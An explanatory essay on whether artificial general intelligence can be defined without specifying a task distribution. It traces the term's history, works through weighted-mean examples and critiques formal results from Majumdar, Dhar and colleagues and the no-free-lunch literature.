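# Can artificial general intelligence be defined without a task distribution?

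## What a definition of general intelligence has to specify

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that does well across many different tasks, unlike a chess program that can beat any human player but do nothing else. Researchers and companies often speak of AGI as a definite threshold, but they disagree about whether any system has crossed it. Some of that disagreement is about the machines, but a good deal of it is about the phrase "many different tasks". The phrase leaves open which tasks count, how much each one counts, how well the machine must do, and how much time, computing power and outside help it may use. Two people who settle these points differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. The underlying question is whether "generally intelligent" has a definite meaning before anyone settles them, as "has a mass of ten kilograms" does, or whether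 it is more like "is nearby", which has no meaning without a reference point.

### Where the term came from

Around the turn of the century, much AI research went into programs for single tasks, such as Deep Blue, the chess system that beat Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal, a broadly capable, humanlike machine.

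Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel explains why he passed over "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. It implied that existing programs were weak, and it already had another meaning in philosophy, where it concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The new phrase also recalled the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

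Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. This is a fairly definite range of work, but he didn't indicate how much weight each task should have.

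Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) were vaguer in their preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that spread the term. They described systems that can handle many kinds of complex problems in many settings and learn to deal with problems unknown to them when they were built. Goertzel and Pennachin conceded that the term was not fully well defined, but preferred it to "human-level intelligence" because they thought human competence varies too much across tasks to be a yardstick for machines of a very different design.

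In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel define intelligence more briefly as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". They admit that this is subjective, because somebody has to judge which goals and environments are complex. They also doubt that people are a clear example of general intelligence. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation, which suggests that human minds are suited to particular kinds of problems.

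Goertzel later added the missing judgement to the definition. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) measures an agent's ability to achieve goals relative to "prior distributions" over goals and environments, which give the probability of each goal and each environment in advance. So one of the people who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" concluded fairly early that a usable definition needed something like a task distribution.

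Most current definitions of general intelligence do not specify a task distribution. IEEE's explainer *Artificial general intelligence* describes a machine whose competence transfers "across arbitrary tasks and domains"; it lists no tasks and acknowledges that no agreed test exists. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without listing the work. A 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind grades systems by level, but as Scientific American pointed out, it leaves open which tasks to use and how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. With so much unspecified, judgments about whether a system is AGI can shift. After OpenAI suggested that its Astra model, released in September 2026, might amount to AGI or come close, Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions the field had reached AGI several years before, while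 by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### The parts of the claim

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a notation for what these definitions leave out. The notation is useful even to readers who reject the paper's conclusions, because each symbol marks a separate decision that someone has to make.

A task τ = (*E*, *U*) consists of an environment *E* in which the system *A* acts and a rule *U* that scores what *A* does there. In a coding task, *E* might be a folder of program files, and *U* might be the share of hidden tests that the finished program passes. Changing *U* to reward readable code instead would create a different task in the same environment.

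The task family, *T* in Majumdar's notation, is the set of tasks that count. People sometimes change it without saying so. Mitchell notes in the Scientific American article that common definitions of AGI stopped covering physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and later doing whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which made *T* smaller.

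The task distribution μ assigns each task in the family a weight that determines how much the task counts, and the weights sum to one. One can read a weight as the probability that the task will come up next or as a measure of the task's importance. The arithmetic is the same either way, though the reasons for choosing the weights may differ.

The resource budget *B* limits the compute, memory, time, tools and samples (examples or practice runs to learn from) that the system may use. One version of Goertzel's formula includes a budget. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, quotes him as adding "using limited computational resources". Using an imaginary IQ test for computers, Pennachin and Goertzel suggest that a program that scores 500 while running on 5,000 machines has more intelligence than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but less "efficient intelligence".

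The performance functional Π(τ, *A*; *B*), or scoring rule, assigns a number, usually between 0 and 1, to the system's behaviour on a task under that budget. While *U* grades a single attempt, the scoring rule typically averages the grades over many attempts, and it may subtract a penalty for resource-intensive tool use or for breaking a constraint.

Two decisions remain. An aggregation rule combines the scores on many tasks into one figure. The commonest is the weighted mean,

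G(*A*) = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, *A*; *B*),

where the sum runs over every task in *T*. One could instead take a quantile, such as the score that the system reaches on at least 90% of the tasks by weight, or simply its worst score. Finally a pass mark θ says how high the combined figure must be before the system earns the word "general". Written out in full, then, "*A* is generally intelligent" becomes: on the tasks in *T*, weighted by μ, scored by Π under the budget *B* and combined by the mean, *A* reaches at least θ.

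### Two systems under two sets of weights

Suppose the family has three tasks. System X is very good at two and poor at the third, and system Y is middling at all three.

| Task | Score of X | Score of Y | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Writing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Physical planning | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted mean of X** | | | **0.79** | **0.46** |
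| **Weighted mean of Y** | | | **0.60** | **0.60** |

Under the first weights, X scores 0.45 for coding, 0.32 for writing and 0.02 for physical planning. Its total is 0.79, well above Y's. Under the second weights, X scores 0.18, 0.16 and 0.12, and its total of 0.46 is below Y's. If the pass mark is 0.55, X counts as "general" under the first weights but not the second, although its behaviour on every task is the same.

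This can happen without extreme weights. If physical planning takes part of the weight and coding and writing split the rest equally, X scores below Y once physical planning has more than about 38% of the total, and below the pass mark at about 46%. Someone who cares mainly about software and someone who cares mainly about warehouses could both defend their weights without either being wrong about X.

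Y passes under any weighting of the three tasks because its scores on them are equal. This result still depends on which tasks are included, so it doesn't show generality without a task distribution. If someone adds a fourth task on which Y scores zero and gives it a tenth of the weight, Y's mean falls to 0.54 and Y fails too.

The pass mark can matter as much as the weights. If it is set at 0.2, both systems are general under any weights, since a weighted mean can never fall below the lowest score in it. A similar issue seems to underlie one of the disagreements that Musser reports. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats the level of intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) barely articulate but general, so he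 dates AGI to those early models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. In the notation above, Agüera y Arcas is asking for a broad *T* and a low θ, while Bach is asking for a tighter *B*, so they could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

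### What "without a task distribution" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different proposals, and an objection that sinks one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most modest option is to name a set of tasks without weighting them. Definitions built on human abilities or human work usually do this. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field (2007, last updated February 2026), the computer scientist Pei Wang lists four readings of the "G". An AGI might be a system that can solve all problems, all problems that humans can solve, or all computable problems, or one that can at least try to solve every problem it can represent. Wang adds that no AGI researcher has proposed the first as a goal. Each reading specifies a set of problems but doesn't rank them.

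A definition needs no weights if it requires a system to pass "all" the tasks. X then fails because it scores 0.2 on physical planning, and Y passes. If the system must pass "most" of the tasks, counting them equally means weighting them equally, and the result depends on how the tasks are divided. X clears 0.55 on two tasks out of three, so it passes most of them. But if physical planning is split into lifting, navigating and assembling, and X scores 0.2 on each, it passes only two out of five, although again nothing about X has changed. "Most economically valuable work" has this difficulty unless its users also specify the unit of work and how they measure its value.

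A more ambitious proposal keeps the weights but claims that one set of them is privileged, so nobody has to choose. Weights over all computable environments cannot be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and infinitely many equal weights cannot sum to one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give more weight to environments that shorter programs can produce. Their measure therefore still contains a task distribution, called the universal distribution. Its appeal is that the weights are meant to come from mathematics rather than from anyone's interests, and the dispute over it is largely about whether they do.

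In the third proposal, performance on tasks is evidence of general intelligence but not part of what it is, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a room's temperature but not part of the temperature. Psychologists call an ability of this kind a latent trait, which they cannot observe directly but infer from the pattern of results across many tasks. The g factor is the best-known candidate: people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this to a single underlying ability. If machines had such a trait, the choice of tasks would affect how accurately one measured it but not whether it existed. The proposal depends on there being such a trait, but the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different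 abilities and some of those abilities are in tension with each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly.

Definitions based on learning efficiency also depend partly on something about the system other than its score. Their defenders care less about a high score than about how little experience the system needed to reach it. Such a definition still has to specify which tasks the system should be learning.

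The relational view conflicts with all of these views. It treats generality as a relation between a system and a chosen set of tasks, weights, scoring rule and budget, rather than as a property of the system alone. Majumdar defends a strict version, in which a claim of AGI that omits these choices is undefined and therefore neither true nor false.

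## The case that generality is relative to chosen tasks

If one system scores at least as high as another on every task in a family, its weighted mean is at least as high under any weights, so the two can be compared without agreeing on a task distribution. But if each system does better than the other on some task, the weights determine which has the higher mean, because putting all the weight on one task favors the system that does better on it. The weights can also determine whether a single system reaches a pass mark, as they did for system X.

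The choice of tasks matters because there is reason to expect real systems to do better at some tasks than others. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any general intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with specific structures that reflect the tasks and environments in which it arose. Memory and training time used for one kind of problem are not available for another.

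There is also reason to doubt that people will agree on one set of weights. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. If they are right, better testing would make scores more accurate but would not settle how much each score should count.

The relational view, in its strongest form, accepts that a system's profile, meaning its score on each task under each budget, is a fact about the system. Deciding from the profile whether the system is general requires weights and a pass mark, which come from whoever is asking. On this view, calling a system "general" describes nothing about it beyond this profile. People who believe in a latent trait would dispute that last claim.

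Goertzel gave the view a mathematical form well before Majumdar did. The definition he proposed in 2010 appears again in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) under the name "pragmatic general intelligence". It is a weighted sum of how far an agent can be expected to achieve each goal in each environment over each length of time. Each weight is the environment's weight multiplied by the goal's weight in that environment. An "efficient" version also divides each achievement by the resources used, so an agent that needs ten times as much computation for the same achievement gets a tenth of the credit.

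Goertzel measures breadth separately, as the entropy of the agent's weighted achievements, which is higher when they are spread more evenly. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* presented a measure of this kind as a rigorous way to tell general AI from narrow AI, but breadth also depends on the weights. Suppose X and Y use equal resources. Under the first weights from the earlier example, Y is broader, with an entropy of 1.36 bits to X's 1.12. Under the second weights, X is broader, with 1.57 bits to Y's 1.37. X is no better at physical planning than before, but the heavy weight on this task, its weakest, makes its weighted achievements nearly even.

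### Majumdar's nine conditions

*The Relativity of AGI* is the fullest formal statement of the relational view. Majumdar begins by rejecting three kinds of one-sentence definition. "Human-level" has no formal baseline, since people differ and the phrase doesn't specify which people, doing which tasks, with what tools. "Solves any problem" is impossible if taken literally, because no program can work out for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Given unlimited time, though, much of it becomes trivial, because a program that tries every possible answer in turn will solve any problem that has an answer it can check. "Learns anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

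Majumdar replaces these with the predicate AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*), which one can read as "*A* is an AGI relative to this task family, task distribution, scoring rule and budget". The predicate is true when the system meets nine conditions, which Majumdar calls axioms:

- Breadth: on a task drawn at random from μ, the system reaches a pass mark with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.
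- Adaptivity: on all but a tolerated share of tasks, the system becomes competent after a limited amount of learning within the task.
- Transfer: practice on some tasks from μ raises the system's mean score on fresh ones by a set amount, compared with the same kind of system without the practice.
- Compositionality: when the system can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them in combination without an explosive increase in resources.
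- Robustness: when someone alters the tasks in a permitted way, the system's score drops by no more than a set amount on all but a tolerated share of them.
- Autonomy: the system succeeds on tasks derived from high-level goals, without anyone reprogramming it for each one.
- Tool use: access to external tools raises the system's mean score by a set amount.
- Calibration: the system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate to within a set margin.
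- Constraint adherence: the system rarely breaks the constraints on its behaviour, and it usually manages to be competent without breaking them.

The four symbols after the bar therefore represent only some of the choices. The definition also needs pass marks and tolerances for the separate conditions, a list of permitted alterations, a way of combining tasks, and a second distribution over goals for the autonomy condition.

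A few of the conditions have odd results. A system that scored 1 on every task without tools could not improve with them, so it would fail the tool-use condition and not count as an AGI. An appendix offers weaker versions of some conditions and claims that the theorems still hold under them. This is plausible for the theorems about task weights, which rely almost entirely on breadth.

### Moving weight onto the failures

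A reader can check most of the proofs with little more than arithmetic, and several of them establish less than Majumdar concludes.

In Proposition 5.1, Majumdar claims that for any collection of two or more task distributions, no test that ignores the distribution can agree with the predicate under all of them. He argues that if a system's scores vary across tasks, its mean changes with the weights, so the verdict on it must change too. This does not follow, because a mean can change without crossing the pass mark. For example, if physical planning gets no more than 40% of the weight, X's mean is at least 0.56, so X passes a mark of 0.55 under all such weightings.

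A repaired version of the proposition holds if the weighted mean decides whether a system passes. For any two different distributions, some possible system passes under one and fails under the other. But this doesn't show that the verdict on any particular system is unsettled, because it only establishes that such a system is possible.

The central claim, Theorem 6.1, is that the same system can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar picks a task the system does well and a task it does badly, puts all the weight on each in turn, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. This works for breadth, but doing well on a single task doesn't show that the system benefits from practice or from tools. The proof therefore doesn't establish that all nine conditions hold under the favourable weighting.

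The gap is easy to close. Suppose a system meets all nine conditions under some distribution but misses the pass mark for breadth on at least one task in the family. Under a distribution that puts all the weight on that task, the system fails the breadth condition and is no longer an AGI. Theorem 6.1 therefore holds for any system that qualifies under some distribution but is not competent at every task in the family. A one-task distribution is too extreme to defend, but the example of X showed that much smaller changes in the weights can also change the verdict.

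Theorem 6.2 is meant to show that very small changes in the task weights can change the verdict on whether a system is general. Majumdar measures the size of a change by total variation distance, which is roughly the share of the total weight that has to move from some tasks to others. The proof gives a small share η of the weight to a task the system fails and leaves the rest to the original distribution. The failure rate is then at least η, so breadth fails once η exceeds the tolerated rate δ. Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can change the verdict, but the proof requires η to be larger than δ.

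The closer a system is to the limit, the smaller the shift needed to disqualify it. Suppose it fails on 2% of tasks by weight and the definition tolerates 5%. A shift of one percentage point can raise the failure rate to 3% at most, so the system still passes. More than three points must move to disqualify it. Arbitrarily small shifts can disqualify only a system exactly at the limit. The result therefore also guarantees that a system that fails on a share *f* of tasks keeps its breadth under any shift smaller than δ − *f*.

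The calibration condition, however, can be that fragile, although Majumdar's proof doesn't use it. The condition applies to every range of stated confidence, no matter how rarely the system reports a value in that range. Suppose there is only one task on which the system would be 97% confident, the system would fail it, and the task currently has no weight. Giving that task a millionth of the weight would break the condition. A definition could avoid this by ignoring very rare confidence values.

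The guarantee doesn't make disagreements about weights harmless. Switching between the two sets of weights in the earlier example moves half of the total weight, far more than three points. People who want different things from a machine may well differ by that much.

Theorem 6.5, on robustness, has a similar problem with tolerances. Majumdar claims that the robustness condition fails if any permitted alteration lowers the score too far on a set of tasks with nonzero weight. The last step of the proof requires 1 to be no greater than 1 minus the tolerated failure rate, which is true only when that rate is zero. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the alteration lowers the score too far on 1%, the condition still holds. With the error corrected, the theorem reduces to the claim that a system fails when its failures exceed the tolerance, which is already in the definition.

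### The worst score as a standard

By Theorem 6.4, if someone else chooses the weights for a finite family of tasks, the lowest weighted mean they can give a system is its lowest score on any single task. They reach it by putting all the weight on that task.

Majumdar calls this theorem "No Distribution-Independent AGI" and infers in the corollary that no distribution-independent test can consist of exceeding a fixed mean under every distribution. The equation supports the opposite conclusion. A system's mean score reaches the pass mark under every distribution exactly when its lowest score does, and one can check the lowest score without choosing any weights. The test therefore requires a system to pass every task, and of the two systems, only Y does.

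This worst-case criterion defines generality without a task distribution. Majumdar accepts elsewhere in the paper that it is well defined, but rejects it because no system could meet it in a rich family of tasks and because adding one adversarial task can ruin any system's result. These are good reasons not to use the criterion, but they don't prove Majumdar's thesis that a claim of AGI without a distribution is undefined.

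The criterion still needs a task family, a scoring rule and a budget. If the family includes one impossible task, every system's worst score is zero, and a chess program does as well as X. Removing the impossible tasks first requires deciding whether "impossible" means impossible for any machine, for any machine within the budget, or only for today's machines.

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind faced this problem in practice when they trained agents in XLand, a simulated world with more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) explains why they didn't rely on the average score. Games with large possible rewards would dominate it, and failures on a small part of the game space would barely affect it. The worst score sets a floor under the average however the games are weighted, but it would not show progress if some games were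 impossible or extremely hard.

They used percentiles instead. They divided each score by an estimate of the best obtainable score on that game and recorded the agent's result at every percentile from the lowest to the median. The follow-up paper, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), explains that an agent whose 20th percentile score is 0.5 scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the games. In the 2021 paper, one agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every recorded percentile and higher at one or more.

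By that rule, neither X nor Y is better when the three tasks have equal weight. Y has the higher lowest score, 0.6 to 0.2, but X has the higher median, 0.8 to 0.6. The method avoids some arguments about weights by leaving such pairs unranked. It still depends on the task distribution, because "80% of the games" depends on how often each kind of game appears. The DeepMind researchers chose the distribution deliberately, limiting the complexity of the goals and sampling to cover a range of competitive and cooperative games. Majumdar's breadth condition is the same kind of percentile requirement.

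### A class of distributions in place of one

According to Majumdar's Corollary 5.1, a claim of AGI is underdetermined unless it specifies a task distribution "or an explicitly delimited admissible class" of them. This is an important concession, because it allows a definite claim without requiring anyone to pick one distribution. For example, a class might contain every weighting that gives physical planning no more than 40%, and a system would be general over that class if it passed under every weighting in it.

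When such limits define the class, the lowest mean comes from giving the worst task as much weight as the limits allow, then the next worst, and so on. If physical planning is limited to 40% of the weight, the other 60% goes to writing, and X's lowest mean is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56.

| Weightings in the class | Lowest mean of X | Lowest mean of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first weights | 0.79 | 0.60 |
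| Physical planning at most 20% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Physical planning at most 40% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Every possible weighting | 0.20 | 0.60 |

This scale runs from a single distribution to the worst-case criterion. A claim of generality over a wider class of distributions is harder to meet, but it holds for more people's purposes.

Using classes of weightings also allows a reply to Majumdar's strictest conclusion, that unqualified claims of AGI are undefined and that AGI timelines are therefore category errors. People often use words without fixing every detail of their meaning. If every weighting that the speakers would accept gives the same verdict, their disagreement about weights doesn't affect whether the claim is true. For example, a pocket calculator isn't generally intelligent under any weighting that puts most weight on tasks other than arithmetic, and it would be strange to call the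 claim that it isn't generally intelligent undefined. The verdict is unsettled only when a system passes under some acceptable weightings and fails under others.

A defender of the relational view can reply that someone has to choose the class too. That is correct, and if values differ as much as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest, perhaps no existing system passes a class wide enough to satisfy everyone. But this conclusion is weaker than Majumdar's, because it makes some claims of AGI indeterminate and leaves others plainly true or false. Which claims are indeterminate depends on how uneven the system is and how much the people involved disagree.

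### What testing can establish

Several of the remaining theorems concern evidence: even with everything specified, Majumdar argues, nobody could reliably find out whether a system qualifies.

Theorem 6.3 is about transfer to new tasks. If a system practises on *n* tasks from μ, the average gap between its score on those tasks and its score on new tasks from μ is at most √(2*I*/*n*). Here *I* is the mutual information between the practice tasks and the trained system, which measures how much the system's final state depends on which tasks it practised on. With 200 practice tasks, the average gap is at most 0.1 when *I* = 1 and at most 0.01 when *I* = 0.01.

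This is a standard result. A small *I* makes the gap small, so the practice score is a better guide to performance on new tasks. Majumdar concludes the opposite in a corollary, that when *I* is small, gains on the practice tasks can't reliably certify gains on the wider distribution. The theorem also places no limit on transfer from one task family to another, because the practice tasks and the new tasks both come from μ.

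In Theorem 6.6, an evaluator draws tasks from μ, watches everything the system does on them, and gives a verdict. Majumdar claims that for every sample size and every rule for reaching a verdict, there are two distributions that the rule can't tell apart any better than a coin toss, even though the system is an AGI under one and not under the other. The first contains only tasks that the system passes, and the second mixes in a task it fails, with slightly more weight than the definition tolerates.

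Suppose the definition tolerates a 4% failure rate and the second distribution gives the failed task 5% of the weight. The chance that a random sample of 100 tasks excludes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An evaluator who rejects the system whenever the failed task appears will always be right under the first distribution and 99.4% of the time under the second. Majumdar's construction is more effective when the tolerance is tiny. If the definition tolerates one failure in 10,000 and the true rate is twice that, a sample of 100 tasks will include a failure only about 2% of the time.

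It remains true, as with any sampling, that cases near the limit are hard to decide. Telling a failure rate of 4% from one of 5% takes roughly 4,600 tasks, if the evaluator wants no more than a 5% chance of error either way. Telling 4.9% from 5% takes about half a million. No fixed sample size is enough for every case, but a system well inside or outside the limit doesn't pose this problem.

Theorem 7.1, the most ambitious, states that no computer program can decide, for every system, whether it meets the definition. Majumdar uses it to argue that an AI can't certify its own generality, or that of a successor it has designed. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all other programs. Rice's theorem depends on the possibility that a program might run forever, but Majumdar's systems all have to stay within a budget.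 If the budget limits time and memory and there are finitely many tasks of limited length, a tester can run the system on each one, record the scores and check the conditions. The question is then decidable, although the test might take longer than anyone could wait. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more careful on a related question about safety, and applies Rice's theorem to systems that must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. In any case, Theorem 7.1 holds μ fixed, so even a sound version would have no bearing on whether generality needs a task distribution.

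### Generality as an alternative to intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, reach a similar definition by a more practical route. They compared language models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of intelligence, with the same models' standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and their results on more ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and picking out names in a text. The models that did better on the puzzles were not reliably better at the rest. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence.

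Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions that usually go together. "Generality" is the aim of doing well across many tasks, "stability" is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and "realism" is the belief that some underlying intelligence explains the results. They keep only the first. They define a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn from a "task environment" *Q*. This is the weighted mean from the opening section, with *Q* in place of μ and no explicit budget. Majumdar calls unqualified claims undefined because they depend on a distribution, whereas Dhar and colleagues treat that dependence as an ordinary part of measurement.

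Dhar and colleagues defend this choice with a thought experiment about three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains the robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another fixes handball and badminton as the tasks that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind the three sports and doesn't find one that works. They take this to show that generality requires neither a fixed task set nor an underlying trait.

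The story shows that one can aim for broad ability without believing in a hidden trait, but its contrast between generality and a fixed set of tasks is weaker. Averaging scores over a fixed set of tasks is the same as choosing a *Q* that gives equal weight to each task in the set and zero to everything else. The two engineers differ in which tasks they weighted. The successful one had the advantage of knowing in advance that polo was on the list, while the unsuccessful one left it out.

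Dhar and colleagues then argue that the mean is not enough, because a model that fails on the easiest tasks can have the same mean as one that fails on the hardest. Following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, they plot a model's success rate at each level of difficulty and calculate how widely its successes are spread along the difficulty scale. They call 1 divided by this spread a direct measure of generality. A model that solves everything up to some level and little beyond it has a small spread, and therefore a high score.

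The measure makes sense when it compares models with the same total success. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to difficulty 2. The first scores about 3.5 and the second about 1.7, so the measure favours the model with no unexpected failures. But a model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores only about 0.11, even though it can do everything the first model can and much more. The formula, as Dhar and colleagues write it, therefore penalises ability as well as rewarding predictability.

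The curve shows the success rate at each difficulty level separately, so it doesn't depend on how many easy or hard tasks the evaluator included. It still depends on which tasks count as equally difficult and how much weight each one has within its level. For example, if coding and physical planning were at the same level, X's success rate there would depend on the mix of the two.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on many tasks gives better guarantees about future performance. Suppose an evaluator draws *n* tasks independently from *Q* and tests a model on *m* examples of each. The estimate of the model's overall performance has one error from the limited examples within each task, which shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*, and another from the limited number of tasks, which shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. They derive a bound with both terms, but then state a much smaller one, 1/√(*nm*), which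 doesn't follow from it. Ignoring constants, with 100 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, the derived bound is about 0.11 and the stated one is 0.001.

The bound they derived is more useful in practice. An error of about 1/√*n* remains however many examples an evaluator adds to the existing tasks, because it comes from not having seen the other tasks in *Q*. A benchmark with ten tasks and a million questions in each still has an error of around 0.3 on this rough scale. Testing a model on more kinds of task usually shows more about how general it is than asking it more questions of the same kind.

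Both bounds assume that the tasks come from *Q*, so any guarantee they give is about *Q*. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators for a "diverse and representative" sample, so they don't have to name a permanent core of important tasks, and the sample can change as people find new uses for models. But a sample has to be representative of some population of tasks, and a hospital and a software company would choose different populations.

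## The no-free-lunch theorems and the reply that the world has structure

Majumdar cites the no-free-lunch theorems against the idea that an AGI could be a machine that "learns anything". Other researchers go further and cite them as proof that general intelligence cannot exist. Opponents usually reply that the theorems describe a world of pure chance, whereas the real world is orderly. This reply is correct, but it is a claim about which problems a system will meet, so it may still rely on a task distribution.

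David Wolpert published the first of the theorems, on learning from examples, in 1996. He and William Macready published a companion theorem on search in 1997.

### What the theorems assume

In the learning theorem, an unknown rule labels each input in a finite set. A learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and guesses the rest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If all possible rules are equally likely, every learner has an expected error rate of (*k* − 1)/*k* on the inputs it hasn't seen, where *k* is the number of possible labels. With two labels this is 50%, no better than guessing at random.

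Besides equal weights, the theorem assumes that learners are scored only on unseen inputs, since otherwise they could gain by remembering what they saw. It also assumes that every mistake counts the same. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that the result can fail under other scoring rules. For example, if confident mistakes are penalized much more heavily than hesitant ones, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 50% does better than the rest.

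Suppose a rule labels each of three inputs "yes" or "no", so there are eight possible rules. If the first two labels are "yes", only two rules still fit, "yes, yes, yes" and "yes, yes, no". If these are equally likely, every learner is right half the time on the third input. If "yes, yes, yes" is three times as likely as the other, a learner that guesses "yes" is right 75% of the time and one that guesses "no" is right 25% of the time.

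The same thing happens across all eight rules. For example, one learner might continue a pattern while another reverses it. After two identical labels, the first guesses the same label again and the second guesses the opposite. When the first two labels differ, both guess "yes".

| Weights on the eight rules | Continues the pattern | Reverses the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 50% | 50% |
| "All yes" and "all no" count three times as much as the others | 67% | 33% |
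| "Yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes" count three times as much as the others | 33% | 67% |

The search theorem is about algorithms that look for a good option among many, examining one at a time, learning its value and never examining the same option twice. If every possible assignment of values to options is equally likely, all such algorithms perform equally well on average, by any measure based on the values they find. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) note in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that an algorithm that moves towards higher values then finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than an algorithm that moves towards lower values.

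This theorem holds exactly when any two assignments that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely, as Igel and Toussaint proved in 2004 and Everitt and colleagues report. It doesn't require all assignments to be equally likely. For example, hiding a single prize at random in one of three boxes meets the condition, even though it gives most assignments zero probability. Finding the prize takes two openings on average, whatever order someone opens the boxes in.

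Both theorems fit the weighted-mean formula from the opening section. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) expresses an algorithm's expected performance as a sum, over problems, of each problem's probability multiplied by a quantity that depends on how the algorithm behaves on it. Wolpert calls an algorithm "aligned" with a distribution when it does well on the problems that the distribution makes likely. The no-free-lunch theorems cover the special case in which μ is uniform over all possible problems, and G(*A*) is then the same for every *A*.

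Replacing the mean with another aggregation rule does not distinguish the learners either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts, three mornings in a row, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 fixed methods of prediction. Every method is right all three times in exactly one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. All 128 therefore have the same mean, quantiles and worst score.

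### Consequences that do not need equal weights

Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and says he never meant to recommend it as a description of the world. It has consequences even for people who think it absurd.

One of these concerns the worst-case criterion, which the previous section described as a way to define generality without weights. With yes/no labels, every learner's average score over all possible rules is one half, so no learner's worst score can be higher than one half. A learner that ignores the data and guesses by coin toss has an expected score of one half on every rule. If the task family includes every possible rule, no system is more general than this learner by the worst-case criterion. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, drew much the same conclusion about search, arguing that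 if general intelligence means being able to optimise on all problems, only random search and its variants qualify. The sensible response is to use a smaller task family, which again means deciding which problems to leave out.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a weaker statement than Wolpert's because it needs no weights: for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. In the three-input example, the learner that continues patterns fails on "yes, yes, no", while the learner that reverses them succeeds. Every such learner has an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another, and in some situation that bias will be wrong.

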